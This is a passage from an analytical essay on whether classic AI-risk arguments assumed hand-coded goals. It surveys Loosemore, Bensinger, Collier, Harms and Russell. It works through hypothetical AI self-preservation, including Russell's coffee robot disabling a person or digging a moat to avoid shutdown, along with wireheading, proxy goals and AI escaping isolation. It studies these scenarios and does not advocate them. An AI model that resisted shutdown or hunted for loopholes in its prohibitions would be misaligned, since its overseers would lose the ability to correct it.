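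The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had made that argument six years earlier, in 2006. He said Yudkowsky's smiling-face machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), Loosemore quoted Hibbard with approval and added that Omohundro, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky found such stories credible because they assumed every future AI would be a "Canonical Logical AI".

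A logical AI has symbols that stand for things in the world and logical rules for combining them into statements. Its goals are also statements, which it breaks down into subgoals, and it tries to maximize the expected value of an explicit utility function. Loosemore allowed such a machine to use neural networks for peripheral tasks, such as recognizing images, but not at its core. He can therefore count the smiling-face machine as a logical AI even though it learned what a smile is from pictures. His objection is that the machine's top-level goal is explicit, though some of that goal's content can come from training.

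The alternative he proposed is a "swarm relaxation" system. Its basic elements needn't stand for anything nameable, and each one adjusts to the others under a large number of weak constraints until the whole system settles. Loosemore expected its motives to work in the same way as its thinking. He gave no formula, but a simple version would score each plan $x$ by its total conflict with the constraints,

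$$C(x) = \sum_i w_i \, v_i(x),$$

where $v_i(x)$ is 1 if the plan violates constraint $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the weight of that constraint. Suppose a robot nanny has one constraint of weight 20 that favours giving people pleasure and 500 constraints of weight 0.1 that draw on everything else it knows about people: they object to being strapped down, they like to see their friends, and so on. The drip satisfies the pleasure constraint. If it violates 400 of the small ones, its score is 40, while leaving everybody alone violates only the pleasure constraint and scores 20. The nanny leaves them alone.

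Loosemore observed that nobody had built a logical AI with anything like human abilities, but that people were already "approximately seven billion" working swarm intelligences. A critic on LessWrong objected that human brains share a common origin, so they count as one example, not seven billion.

In another exchange there, Loosemore argued that a weak-constraint system could go badly wrong only if thousands of constraints failed simultaneously and independently. If 20 constraints each fail independently one time in ten, all 20 fail together only once in $10^{20}$ cases. But if all 20 come from the same flawed training examples, they might fail together one time in ten. Loosemore also said that neural networks had long been able to find the weights that produce the correct outputs. His opponent answered that this works only for narrow, well-understood problems with comprehensive training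 sets, and pointed to conclusions that intelligent people have reached, including forced sterilization. People have plenty of constraints against it, but other constraints sometimes outweigh them. He later added that the makers of such a system would have to decide what to train it to do before they trained it.

The opponent had the stronger argument. Loosemore shows that a machine with many concerns needn't act on one literal reading of one instruction, but he doesn't show how it would acquire the right concerns in the right proportions. The mathematics of utility also still applies to his system, since a machine that minimizes $C(x)$ is maximizing a single number, $-C(x)$.

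Loosemore also attacked what he called the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", the assumption that an AI would treat its own conclusions as certain. If the programmers told the nanny that its drip plan was the product of a design error, he said, the story would work only if the nanny replied that it didn't care. But he argued that a superintelligence would know that its concepts are vague and that it has to cut its searches short, so it couldn't treat its conclusions as certain. He predicted that it would notice the contradiction and rebuild itself as a swarm system.

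Defenders answered, as one can answer Pinker, that knowing what its makers meant wouldn't make the machine care, and that doubting its reasoning wouldn't make it doubt its goal. They added that programmers must get an AI to care about their intentions while it is still too simple to understand them, so they can't leave the job to the superintelligence it later becomes. This is a good answer to the prediction that the machine would repair itself, because it would repair its goal only if it considered the goal faulty.

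Loosemore did better on safeguards. He proposed "checking code" that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered something similar in 2011 and liked the idea, but he warned that a machine built to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of Loosemore's paper, calls this a bait-and-switch, because a machine that must ask before acting would also have to ask before rewiring anyone. Yudkowsky was describing code that tries to increase approval, which rewiring brains would do, while Loosemore's code requires approval before every action. Loosemore's version is safer, although programmers can refuse only the plans that the machine describes to them honestly.

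Loosemore's best textual evidence comes from *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), which compares a superintelligence to a "Golem Genie" that recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values. He could also have cited a footnote where Muehlhauser and Helm explain that by an advanced AI's goal system they mean a future design with a utility function that encodes value for states of affairs, not "today's reinforcement learning agents". Another note leaves out AI based on the human mind, including whole brain emulation, for reasons of space. So at least one classical paper did envision an AI with an explicit utility function. But Muehlhauser and Helm don't say in the footnote that a person would write that function, and their note on emulation shows that they knew of other routes to advanced AI.

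### The switch to reinforcement learning

Loosemore also complained that defenders changed the scenario when he proposed a fix. Omohundro had warned that an AI would resist being switched off and grab resources unless its makers took special precautions. Loosemore thought this was almost trivial to prevent by adding a supergoal that limits how far instrumental goals can override everything else. In the discussion around his *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, he said that whenever he suggested this, defenders replied that the AI would develop through reinforcement learning, with no human around to write the supergoal. He called this manoeuvre "utterly universal" and gave as examples the researcher Daniel Dewey and, less certainly, Omohundro himself, both at a 2014 symposium.

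One commenter answered that two conversations didn't establish a pattern, and that neither Omohundro's paper nor Bostrom's *Superintelligence* relied on reinforcement learning. He thought their arguments were about how a capable goal-seeking system behaves, however it is built. Another commenter objected to the supergoal, arguing that engineers can't forbid an AI to seek power until they define power in terms the AI can apply. For example, telling a chess program to limit its power doesn't specify whether it may move its queen or take a piece.

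Loosemore had a fair complaint about some conversations. If a story begins with engineers who carefully wrote a goal, replacing them halfway through with a learning process changes what they could have done to prevent the disaster. But defenders didn't invent the learning version to escape his complaint, since learned goals were part of the dispute eight years before the symposium. In a 2006 email, *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard quotes Yudkowsky defending his example as "a problem that is general to supervised learning and reinforcement", the methods Hibbard had proposed using. Loosemore's own remedy is a goal that a person writes and puts at the top of the machine, the same kind of design he accused others of imagining.

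His main complaint is that the scenarios collapse without a logical machine that obeys one explicit goal. He also made a claim about what Omohundro, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky assumed, and the paper by Muehlhauser and Helm gives that claim some support. But a learned goal can go wrong too, so the fact that nobody will write the goal by hand isn't enough to show that the scenarios depend on such a machine.

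### Cannell and the paperclip problem

Jacob Cannell accepted that observation and still expected danger. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), he argued that combining a simple architecture with general-purpose learning was a path to AGI, and perhaps the only viable one. Neural networks had recently learned to play Atari games, and some had developed internal representations that resembled those in matching regions of the cortex.

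In the comments, Cannell said that programming in goals directly "does not really apply" to a machine like this. Its makers would have to give it a rough initial utility function and then train it in just the right way. He compared it to an infant, who starts with simple reward circuitry and learns complex values from adults. A paperclip maximizer seemed unlikely to him because "paperclip" is a complicated concept to build into a learning machine. He worried more about drives that are easy to specify, such as maximizing knowledge or keeping as many future options open as possible, and thought a machine with such a drive might turn out like a sociopath.

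Cannell made the research claim and rejected the dependence claim. He thought MIRI relied on an outdated model of the brain and should pay more attention to how machines learn values, but he also thought a badly raised learning machine could be dangerous. He proposed raising AGIs somewhat as people raise children, testing them in simulated worlds, and not copying the ones that turned out badly. However, an AGI that behaves well in a simulation may still behave badly outside it.

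One commenter in the discussion noticed that some machine-learning people dismissed MIRI's paperclip story on sight because they thought nobody would program a general AI's goals so directly. The commenter thought this reaction was fair but missed the point, and suggested a paper showing that most of the standard arguments also hold for an AI that acquires its goals "in a more organic manner". Another reader agreed, and said it had taken some extra effort to look past the paperclip example and see that human values are hard to specify under any machine-learning approach. These are two readers' impressions, but they suggest that by 2015 the example was putting off some of the people it should have persuaded.

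Loosemore explained the persistence of the old picture less charitably, saying that MIRI treated AI without utility functions as unthinkable. A commenter replied that Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, had listed reasons why researchers might need to move beyond utility functions and put the chance at about 15%. Another commenter blamed the ambiguity of "utility function", saying that defenders rely on the broad, descriptive sense and then draw conclusions that need a function that is explicit code, never changes, or describes the machine's goals in detail. This charge is more careful than Loosemore's because it doesn't require anybody to have believed in hand-written goals, and readers can check it argument by argument.

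### From written goals to coherent ones

As training became the normal way to build AI, saying that nobody would write an AI's goals by hand was no longer much of a criticism. Critics turned to assumptions that could also be wrong about trained machines. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) complained that studies of superintelligence had typically cast AI as the mind of "a rational utility-directed agent", an abstraction that began as an idealized model of human decision makers. Like Karnofsky, Drexler was making a claim about how the texts described AI agency, and it would hold even if every author had expected the agent to learn its goals.

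Tom Adamczewski's 2019 essay on the shift in arguments for AI risk traced how the case for worrying about AI had changed since Bostrom's book, with some writers dropping the assumption of a sudden jump in capability. The date of an argument therefore matters when judging what the texts assumed, because a criticism of an argument from 2014 may not apply to one from 2019. But a change in the arguments about speed isn't evidence that anybody once expected hand-written goals.

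In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objected to picturing AI models as pursuing one narrow goal. Models like Anthropic's get most of their behaviour from training, so his objection concerns the narrowness of the goal rather than who writes it. It bears on a revised form of the dependence claim. A risk argument that needs a machine that will sacrifice everything else to one aim doesn't apply to a model with many loosely connected motives, wherever those motives came from. An argument that needs only a capable system with some harmful motives would still apply.

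The objection's target shifted unevenly between programmed goals and the single maximizing agent. Karnofsky was already questioning the single maximizing agent in 2012, three years before Cannell wrote about programmed goals, and Clara Collier was still describing the AI in Yudkowsky's old posts as "hand-coded" in 2025. The version of the objection that could still trouble someone who expected AI to learn did change. Replacing a written goal with a learned one answers Loosemore on that point, but it doesn't answer Amodei, because the learned goal in the revised argument may be just as single-minded.

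Some of these critics knew each other's work. Loosemore presented his ideas at a 2006 workshop whose proceedings Goertzel co-edited, and the two wrote a chapter together in 2012. Loosemore's 2014 paper builds on Hibbard's reply to Yudkowsky. Karnofsky seems to have reached his objection separately. He developed it in a 2011 exchange with Jaan Tallinn and argued from ordinary software, whereas Goertzel argued from his own AGI designs and Cannell from the brain.

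It is harder to tell whether Pinker drew on Loosemore. His 2018 article uses the dopamine drip and the smiley faces, both of which Loosemore had attacked four years earlier, and gives much the same reply. But Loosemore had taken the drip from a 2012 New Yorker article by the psychologist Gary Marcus and the smiley faces from Yudkowsky, so Pinker could have found both examples without reading Loosemore.

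## The reply that no such assumption was made

Defenders of the classical authors think the critics have mistaken an illustration for the problem. They say the worry was that nobody knew how to get a good goal into a machine by any method, never that an engineer would type in a bad one. In their view, typing a goal in was just the easiest method to picture.

On this reading, assuming a hand-built machine makes the problem easier. Engineers who could write any goal they liked into a machine would still have to know which goal to write, and training adds the risk that the machine learns a different one.

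Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, made this argument in December 2025 in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an appeal for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum. He said Yudkowsky's point was that making an AI safe would be hard even for people who had built it from parts they fully understood. Engineers now train systems they don't understand, which Sabien thought left even less reason for hope.

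He compared this to another misunderstanding. People used to tell MIRI that any competent laboratory would keep a dangerous AI off the internet and let only a few trusted staff talk to it. MIRI answered that a clever enough AI could still escape. Laboratories later routinely connected their models to the internet, and some people concluded that MIRI had predicted wrongly, although the assumption that laboratories would isolate their AIs came from the people MIRI was answering.

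If Sabien is right, a passage about a hand-written goal need not be a forecast, but this has to be checked for each passage. Authors usually signal when they are granting something for the sake of argument, and one who recommends building AI by hand is doing more than that.

### A genie that understands the wish

Rob Bensinger, who has long worked at MIRI, set out the core of this defence in a 2013 LessWrong post, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. He was answering Loosemore's claim that a machine that couldn't tell happiness from a dopamine drip would be too confused to be dangerous.

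Bensinger imagines a man who overlooks the possibility that a superintelligence understands his wish perfectly well and has no interest in granting it. The man asks the machine to fulfil his values and ends up sitting in a heap of ashes. He concludes that this disaster is impossible, because a superintelligence can't be too stupid to understand him or too weak to do what he asked, and it can't hate him, since nobody built it to.

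Bensinger compared three plans for getting a machine to act on human values. Programmers could build a machine that follows the real meaning of its instructions and then instruct it to satisfy people's preferences, build one that works out what people prefer and acts on it, or write particular human values into the machine. Only the last plan requires anyone to write the values by hand, so by 2013 at least one defender was treating hand-written values as one option among several. He didn't think the other plans avoided the problem. He agreed that a machine that reliably cares what its makers mean would be safe, but he thought that knowing how to build one would amount to having solved the problem already.

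He also explained why a machine might become intelligent without becoming good. It is easy to build a feedback loop that rewards a machine for being smarter, but hard to build one that rewards it for better answers to ethical dilemmas. A robot that misjudges a desk's weight drops the desk and can learn from that, but a robot that places too little value on the night guard's sleep gets no correction unless a person notices and objects. This part of the argument applies directly to trained machines and doesn't require a hand-written goal.

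Still, Bensinger wrote about programming and coding throughout, so a reader could reasonably conclude that he expected people to build AI by hand. His premise that programmers must make a machine care about their intentions before it can understand them also fits modern AI poorly. A modern language model learns to interpret much of what people mean before its developers tune its behaviour, and critics such as Matthew Barnett think this weakens the old case. But the developers still have to get the model to act on what it understands, and Bensinger was right that understanding alone doesn't do that.

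### Crafted in 2006, grown in 2025

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In the second chapter, they say that engineers now grow AIs rather than craft them, running a training process without designing the mind that comes out. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as a reason to expect strange goals, since people who grow an AI can't program its ethics by hand.

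Collier objected in her review that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, "when he assumed that AIs would be crafted", but for a different reason. By her account, he thought then that a rapidly self-improving AI would undergo a sudden, extreme shift in its values. If strange goals follow whether people craft an AI or grow it, she argued, the danger comes from superintelligence itself, and how people built earlier systems is irrelevant. She thought the authors used facts about present-day AI when those helped their case and relied on pure reasoning when they didn't.

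Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). "To my memory this was never the argument," he wrote. As he remembered it, the argument was that people didn't know how to encode good values directly, or how to encode a "meta-process" that would arrive at them. He acknowledged some discussion of values drifting, and some research on "tiling agents", which is about how a machine could build a successor, or rewrite itself, and be confident that the new version would keep the old one's goals. But he couldn't recall Yudkowsky ever being optimistic about coding the right values by hand, or worrying only about whether they would survive self-improvement.

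Harms's reply answers what Collier said about Yudkowsky's reasons better than what she said about his machines. She said that he pictured hand-built AIs, which Harms doesn't deny, not that he was optimistic about hand-written values. Both halves of Harms's formula start with people encoding something. If the "meta-process" is a training process, the old argument covers modern AI. If it is a procedure that programmers write out for discovering what people want, the machine is still hand-built, and only the content of its values is left for it to find. Harms doesn't say which he means, though his formula does suggest that the problem was always broader than a badly written list.

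Harms also passed on a remark Yudkowsky had made a few days earlier about how the expected failure has changed. The older worry was a near miss, an AI that "cares about love, life, happiness, fun" and several other good things but not about music or freedom. Yudkowsky now thinks the technology is too crude to get that close. He expects training to get some terms of the utility function roughly right in familiar situations, while the highest-scoring outcomes are ones the AI's makers never intended.

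For example, a companion robot might be trained in homes where the people who exchange the most messages with friends are also the happiest. It might learn to value messages, which would do no harm in those homes. But if it could increase the number of messages without limit, it would have little use for friends, because messages can be generated much faster than friends can type them.

The older failure looks like a line missing from a list. That is the usual fault of a programmed goal, although training could leave something out too. Yudkowsky's remark therefore slightly supports Collier's description of the early picture. It also counts against her complaint that nothing about the core story has changed, since he now expects a different kind of mistake.

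Collier predicted that Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the dynamics of superintelligence don't depend on any particular architecture, and Harms answered "Yes! Exactly!" She had also asked why, in that case, their book spends so long on particular architectures. Harms replied that it helps to discuss systems readers know, and that those systems show how little researchers understand about what goes on inside an AI. In his view, growing AIs makes an existing problem worse.

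Collier answered Harms in the comments, saying she didn't have time to address every point. She conceded that she had described the intelligence explosion in its most extreme form and that this was inaccurate. She still thought the book's argument needed a radical break between the first dangerous AI and everything before it, and that gradual progress might give people more than one chance. She also doubted that every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world, and she defended the alchemists, to whom the book compares optimistic AI researchers. She didn't address Harms's denial about the 2006 argument or return to whether Yudkowsky's early AIs were hand-coded.

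Given that warning, Collier's silence isn't a concession. She later revised the review to mention Yudkowsky's response to an earlier version, but kept the claim that in 2006 he assumed people would craft AIs. Neither she nor Harms quoted anything he wrote that year.

Another argument in the same thread went better because everyone had the text. Collier wrote that Sable, the fictional AI in the book, develops "neuralese", a way of reasoning that people can't read. A commenter objected that Sable's engineers had built it that way. Collier reread the passage and accepted that she had missed the engineers' part, then pointed to page 123, where Sable's thoughts turn into something like a different language again. Although the book had come out that same month, they had needed to check it. Afterwards they disagreed far less about what it said, though they still disagreed about what this implied.

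### The Facebook comments

The EA Forum dispute was about a claim Yudkowsky had allegedly made around 2015 or 2016. Commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, Yarrow Bouchard quoted Collier's review and added that Yudkowsky had still been saying then that symbolic AI was more likely than deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) to lead to AGI. According to Bouchard, Yudkowsky later switched to deep learning without explaining why and hardly changed his argument.

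Sabien remembered it differently, saying that for as long as he had known Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky had been "fairly agnostic" about how people would build AGI and had offered his guesses "with a sort of casual shrug". He drew a comparison with the chess program Stockfish, whose moves are hard to predict although it's easy to predict that it will win. Whether symbolic AI or deep learning got to AGI first, he said, had never been crucial to the case. Bouchard thought that no argument could cover every conceivable AGI, and that Yudkowsky must be making specific assumptions about the technology and ought to spell them out.

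Another commenter called the claim about symbolic AI "made up" and pointed to Yudkowsky's 2008 post on logical and connectionist AI, which dismissed GOFAI as a route to general intelligence. Bouchard stood by the claim. He said it came from a discussion in a Facebook group, and that Yudkowsky might have distinguished symbolic AI from GOFAI or changed his mind after 2008. Someone asked whether Bouchard could find the discussion.

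On 18 January 2026, Bouchard added a correction to the comments after finding the Facebook exchanges with Yudkowsky and Bensinger, which dated from around 2016 to 2018. Bouchard had "misremembered some important details" of them, and wrote that readers should treat the earlier account as "unreliable memory". Bouchard put similar notices on other EA Forum comments that had repeated the story.

The old comments showed that the recollection was wrong in important ways. The correction removes a piece of evidence that Yudkowsky favoured symbolic AI in those years, but because it doesn't list the mistaken details, it doesn't establish what he did favour or show that he had expected deep learning to succeed. Even an accurate recollection would have been about the machine's reasoning, not its goals.

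The memory had also become firmer. In *When did Eliezer Yudkowsky change his mind about neural networks?* (2023), Bouchard dated the discussion to somewhere between 2014 and 2017 and couldn't remember which Facebook group it was in. Bouchard recalled Yudkowsky saying that the success of deep learning was some evidence in its favour, but that neural networks still weren't the royal road to AGI. Bouchard also recalled him leaning towards symbolic AI, but remembered this "less clearly". Two years later, this part was central to the charge and appeared without that caveat.

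If people usually present the debate as deep learning against symbolic AI, it's easy to remember someone's doubts about deep learning as a preference for symbolic AI. But that person might favour evolutionary search, programs that reason with probabilities, or no particular approach.

In the replies to Bouchard's 2023 post, one commenter said Yudkowsky had never denied that neural networks could work. The commenter remembered his main objection as being that they were black boxes and would be extremely difficult to make safe, and said that he and nearly everyone else on LessWrong had been wrong about the timing. Another commenter guessed that Yudkowsky changed his mind because of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion Go player in 2016. This commenter had once heard someone who worked at MIRI say that the match surprised Yudkowsky. That is third-hand evidence about his beliefs,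 but it suggests 2016 as a year to look at.

### How far to trust the recollections

Most of these people have something at stake. Harms and Sabien work for the organization whose record is in question, and Sabien was writing under an appeal for $6 million. Bouchard was arguing that donors should be much more sceptical of that appeal. These stakes make a statement against the speaker's own side more credible, though they don't make anyone wrong. Bouchard's correction is the clearest case, and documents also supported it. The LessWrong commenter's admission about timing and Harms's mention of the work on tiling agents deserve some extra weight for the same reason.

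The memories also cover different years. Harms was recalling an argument from 2006 almost two decades later. The earliest year Sabien mentions for his own view of Yudkowsky's argument is 2015, so his impression of a relaxed agnostic may be accurate but still a poor guide to 2006. Unlike these recollections, Collier's claim is about old published posts, so anyone can check it.

Harms's "never" is harder to support from memory than Bouchard's claim, which a single Facebook comment could have proved. However many conversations Harms remembers, they can't prove that Yudkowsky never relied mainly on a shift in values, and one essay from 2006 could show that he did.

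Memory is better evidence for things that people don't write down, such as the "casual shrug" Sabien describes. A guess that looks confident in print may have come across as tentative in conversation, and it would be fair to consider that when judging how strongly Yudkowsky held a view. But it doesn't change what he published, and people who knew him only through his posts had only the text to go on.

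Only writing from the time can show whether Yudkowsky in 2006 expected goals to go wrong because people couldn't specify them, because self-improvement would change them, or for both reasons. The same is true of whether he described hand-built AI as a prediction, as his own plan, or as a concession to people who expected it. The most useful passages would be early ones about a machine that learns its goal from examples or rewards. If he explained before deep learning took off how such a machine could learn the wrong thing, Harms's broad version of the argument doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

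## Russell's view that the field itself builds machines with fixed objectives

Stuart Russell accepts much of the critics' description, but he thinks people really do build AI that way. In the 2019 exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, another AI researcher, Francesca Rossi, asked why anyone would build machines that weren't aligned with human values. "That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell answered. He said the field assumes that a machine's objective is fixed and known, and he referred the others to the textbook he had co-written ("check the textbook!").

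Russell says that giving a machine a fixed objective is ordinary engineering practice, and that this practice is the danger. Yudkowsky's defenders, by contrast, say that the machine with one badly chosen objective was only an illustration. If Russell is right, LeCun's criticism that such a design is "unbelievably stupid" also applies to his own field's methods.

### The standard model

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) calls the practice of building machines with fixed objectives the standard model. It defines a machine as intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. Machines have no objectives of their own, so, Russell writes, "we build optimizing machines, we feed objectives into them, and off they go." Control engineers do the same when they minimize a cost function, and so do statisticians when they minimize a loss. Russell worries that AI researchers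 will get too good at building such machines, because a better optimizer does more harm when its objective is wrong.

Russell is partly criticizing his own teaching. The first edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig, in 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which reached no firm conclusion. By 2013 he thought that question might be the most important one facing humanity. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) says he thinks the field went wrong in the 1980s, when researchers accepted that a machine would be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of its actions but kept assuming that it would know its objective perfectly.

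Russell's plainest statement about who supplies the objective is in *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), a short essay for Edge.org. He wrote that the main concern was a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions. Quality here means expected utility, "where the utility function is, presumably, specified by the human designer". He saw two problems. The function may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down, and a capable enough system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources so that it can finish its task.

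He also explained why a small omission from the objective can do great harm. Suppose the outcome depends on $n$ variables and the objective includes only $k$ of them. An optimizer will often push the other $n-k$ to extreme values, because the objective doesn't penalize changes in them and even a slight gain is enough reason to make one. In *Human Compatible*, a passenger tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible. If the car takes this literally, it drives at 180 miles per hour. If the passenger also tells it to obey the speed limit, it accelerates and brakes as hard as it can and swerves through the traffic.

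The 2014 sentence is good evidence for the textual claim because Russell, one of the four dominant classical authors, was describing the general case and presumed that a person would specify the utility function. His "presumably" suggests that he was reporting normal practice and didn't think it needed an argument. In another piece for Edge, he said that AI had followed operations research, statistics and economics in treating the utility function as "exogenously specified", meaning that it comes from outside the system. But specifying a function covers more than typing a goal into a planner, as his examples show.

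### Wiener's learning machines and King Midas

Russell traces the warning to Norbert Wiener, who had seen a checkers program by Arthur Samuel learn to beat its creator. Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) explains how such programs work. The simplest kind gives fixed numerical weights to things like pieces gained and freedom of movement, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program occasionally stops to review its past games and adjusts the weights to those that would have correlated best with winning, while the definition of a win stays fixed. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

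Wiener then imagined a learning machine that decides when to press the button in a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. In this founding example of the standard model, people write the rules for victory and get them wrong, but the machine learns its policy through training.

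The sentence Russell quotes comes near the end. Wiener wrote that if people use a machine they can't interfere with once it has started, they had better make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want. He explained that they can't interfere because the machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for them to learn what is happening in time, but Russell's version leaves this out. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before he finds out he should have stopped production six months earlier. An owner who checked the warehouse every morning could have managed with a much worse objective. Wiener's warning was therefore as much about speed as about purpose, and LeCun's demand that people be able to correct a machine's objective directly addresses that warning.

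Russell calls this difficulty the King Midas problem. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got his wish, and starved because his food turned to gold too. Russell uses the legend to argue that people can't state their purposes completely and correctly, even when the purpose is good, whereas Pinker uses it to make the fear of AI look childish. In one of Russell's modern versions, people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It develops a catalyst that works very quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Their only mistake was not mentioning oxygen, which hardly anybody would have thought to do.

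### How learning systems fall under the model

Russell treats learning as one way of pursuing a fixed objective, though critics often treat it as the alternative to one. In reinforcement learning, he writes, the purpose that people put into the machine is the reward function. DeepMind's DQN program learned to play 49 Atari games from the pixels on the screen without being told how, but its designers had chosen the game's score as its reward.

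In supervised learning, where a program learns from examples labeled with the right answers, the objective is usually to make as few errors as possible. Russell thinks this is harmless while the program is used only for perception, which even a safe superintelligence would need to do accurately. It becomes a problem when the program's output is also an action, such as posting a label on somebody's photograph, because then it matters which errors the program makes.

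Suppose a program gives a blurred photograph a 60% chance of showing an animal and a 40% chance of showing a person. If every mistake carries a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.4 for the label "animal" and 0.6 for "person", so the program posts "animal". If the loss for calling a person an animal is raised to 100 and the probabilities stay the same, the expected loss for "animal" rises to 40, and the program posts "person".

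In 2015 Google Photos labelled the software engineer Jacky Alciné and his friend as gorillas. Russell thinks Google had almost certainly assigned the same penalty to every mistake, so that this one counted as no worse than confusing two breeds of terrier. With 1,000 labels there are 999,000 possible confusions, and nobody is going to set a separate penalty for each. He proposes that the program treat the penalties as uncertain, ask its designers about some of them, and refuse to label some pictures. He also concedes that it is unclear how the error happened. A program trained on too few photographs of Black people could have made the same mistake even with well-chosen penalties, and then its perception would have been at fault. The case shows that an error measure can contain a value judgement that nobody meant to make, but that judgement may not have caused this error.

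His other main example is a social media program that is rewarded when users click. Its designers expect it to show people what they like. But it can also get more reward by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict, and Russell argues that people with extreme political views are more predictable. The program needs no model of people to do this, since it only has to repeat whatever has led to more clicks. Russell also blames such programs for the resurgence of fascism, though his point doesn't depend on that much larger claim. The example shows how a program with a hand-written objective can arrive at a strategy its designers never specified.

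An objective can be "fixed" in Russell's sense even if engineers replace it every year, because the machine treats each version as final. When LeCun said that Facebook had changed its target, Russell replied that one had to assume the new target was fixed as well. He also described fossil-fuel companies as maximizers of a fixed objective, profit. The standard model requires that the objective come from outside the system and that the system never doubt it. That covers a hand-written planner, a trained game player and an oil company, so accepting the model doesn't commit Russell to symbolic AI.

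Russell did know of methods that don't fit this description. In *Human Compatible* he mentions whole brain emulation and the simulated evolution of programs, says they guarantee that people won't understand how the result works, and dismisses them as "so obviously a bad idea".

### The price of coffee

In Russell's coffee example, the robot's only reward comes from fetching the coffee, and it has a button that would disable a person who might switch it off. Say the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 0.1 chance that the person switches the robot off before it arrives. Then

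$$EU(\text{leave the person alone}) = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9,$$

$$EU(\text{disable the person}) = 1.$$

The robot presses the button, and would do so even if the chance were one in a million, because its reward includes no penalty for pressing it. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation", and he was right about the robot he defined.

LeCun's safeguard is a penalty $c$ for disabling the person. Pressing the button is now worth $1 - c$, so the robot leaves the person alone whenever $c$ is greater than 0.1. A penalty of 10 would seem to be far more than enough, and in this small world LeCun is right that one extra term prevents the disaster.

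The penalty $c$ must be greater than $pV$, where $V$ is the value of the task and $p$ is the chance of being switched off. If the engineers give the same robot a task worth 1,000, the threshold rises to 100, and a penalty of 10 is no longer enough. They could set $c$ at a million to be safe. But if the robot has a one in 100,000 chance of accidentally knocking somebody out on its way to the kitchen, it won't set off, because the expected penalty is 10, which is more than the coffee is worth.

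Russell's main answer is that the list would have to be very long. The logician Moshe Vardi had proposed telling the robot to fetch the coffee without disabling its off switch. Russell replied that the robot might surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas. In the numbers above, suppose that the effort of digging the moat subtracts 0.02. The moat is then worth 0.98 to the robot, compared with 0.9 for leaving the switch alone, and the penalty for disabling people doesn't apply. The engineers can add a penalty for moats, but the robot can lock the door instead. Any way of preventing shutdown that isn't on the list and subtracts less than 0.1 is better for the robot than leaving the switch alone.

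Russell's loophole principle is that if a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring something about, people generally won't be able to write prohibitions that stop it. His evidence is that governments have spent thousands of years trying and failing to write tax law without loopholes. This analogy doesn't prove the principle, and it is strongest when the machine is better at finding loopholes than its makers are at foreseeing them.

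Russell accepts that the list can be good enough for weaker machines. If engineers keep adding considerations, the airport car will eventually drive roughly like a skilled person in a bit of a hurry. Driving has only local effects, and engineers can test a car in simulators or with a professional driver ready to take over. He doesn't think this will work for a superintelligent system that acts on the whole world, because engineers can't simulate the whole world and won't get a second try. So he and LeCun disagree more about whether people will have time to repair a bad objective than about whether anyone can write a perfect one.

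The same disagreement underlies Russell's answer to Pinker, who trusts engineers' culture of safety to deal with the risk. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a 2019 article adapted from his book, Russell replied that such a culture works because people point out how things could fail, and that in AI "the standard model is the failure mode".

A robot that had learned in training to value coffee at 1 would make the same choice, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on where the goal came from. LeCun's safeguard would be harder to install in that robot, though, because engineers can't simply add a term to a goal they didn't write.

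### A machine that doesn't know its objective

Russell proposes removing the robot's reason to avoid being switched off. Its only aim would be to satisfy human preferences, which it would be uncertain about at first and would learn from what people do. He models this as an assistance game, in which a person and a robot work for the same reward but only the person knows what it is. In his example, a robot called Robbie can book a hotel for its owner, Harriet, and thinks that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. Booking at once has an expected value of 10, and giving up has a value of 0. Robbie can also explain the plan and let Harriet switch it off. She would do so if she disliked the hotel, which has a 40% chance and gives a value of 0. Otherwise she would let Robbie go ahead, and the average value would be 30. Waiting is therefore worth $0.4 \times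 0 + 0.6 \times 30 = 18$, more than booking at once, so Robbie leaves the off switch alone even without a penalty for touching it. This works only while Robbie can learn something from Harriet's choice. If Robbie is sure that she values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents, and she really values it at 12, it will end up certain that the answer is 25 and stop asking. It might also turn the sky orange to improve the climate slightly, if the colour of the sky isn't among the things it thinks she could care about. Russell's solution is for the robot never to rule out any possible preference in advance, but in 2019 he knew of no working system that managed this.

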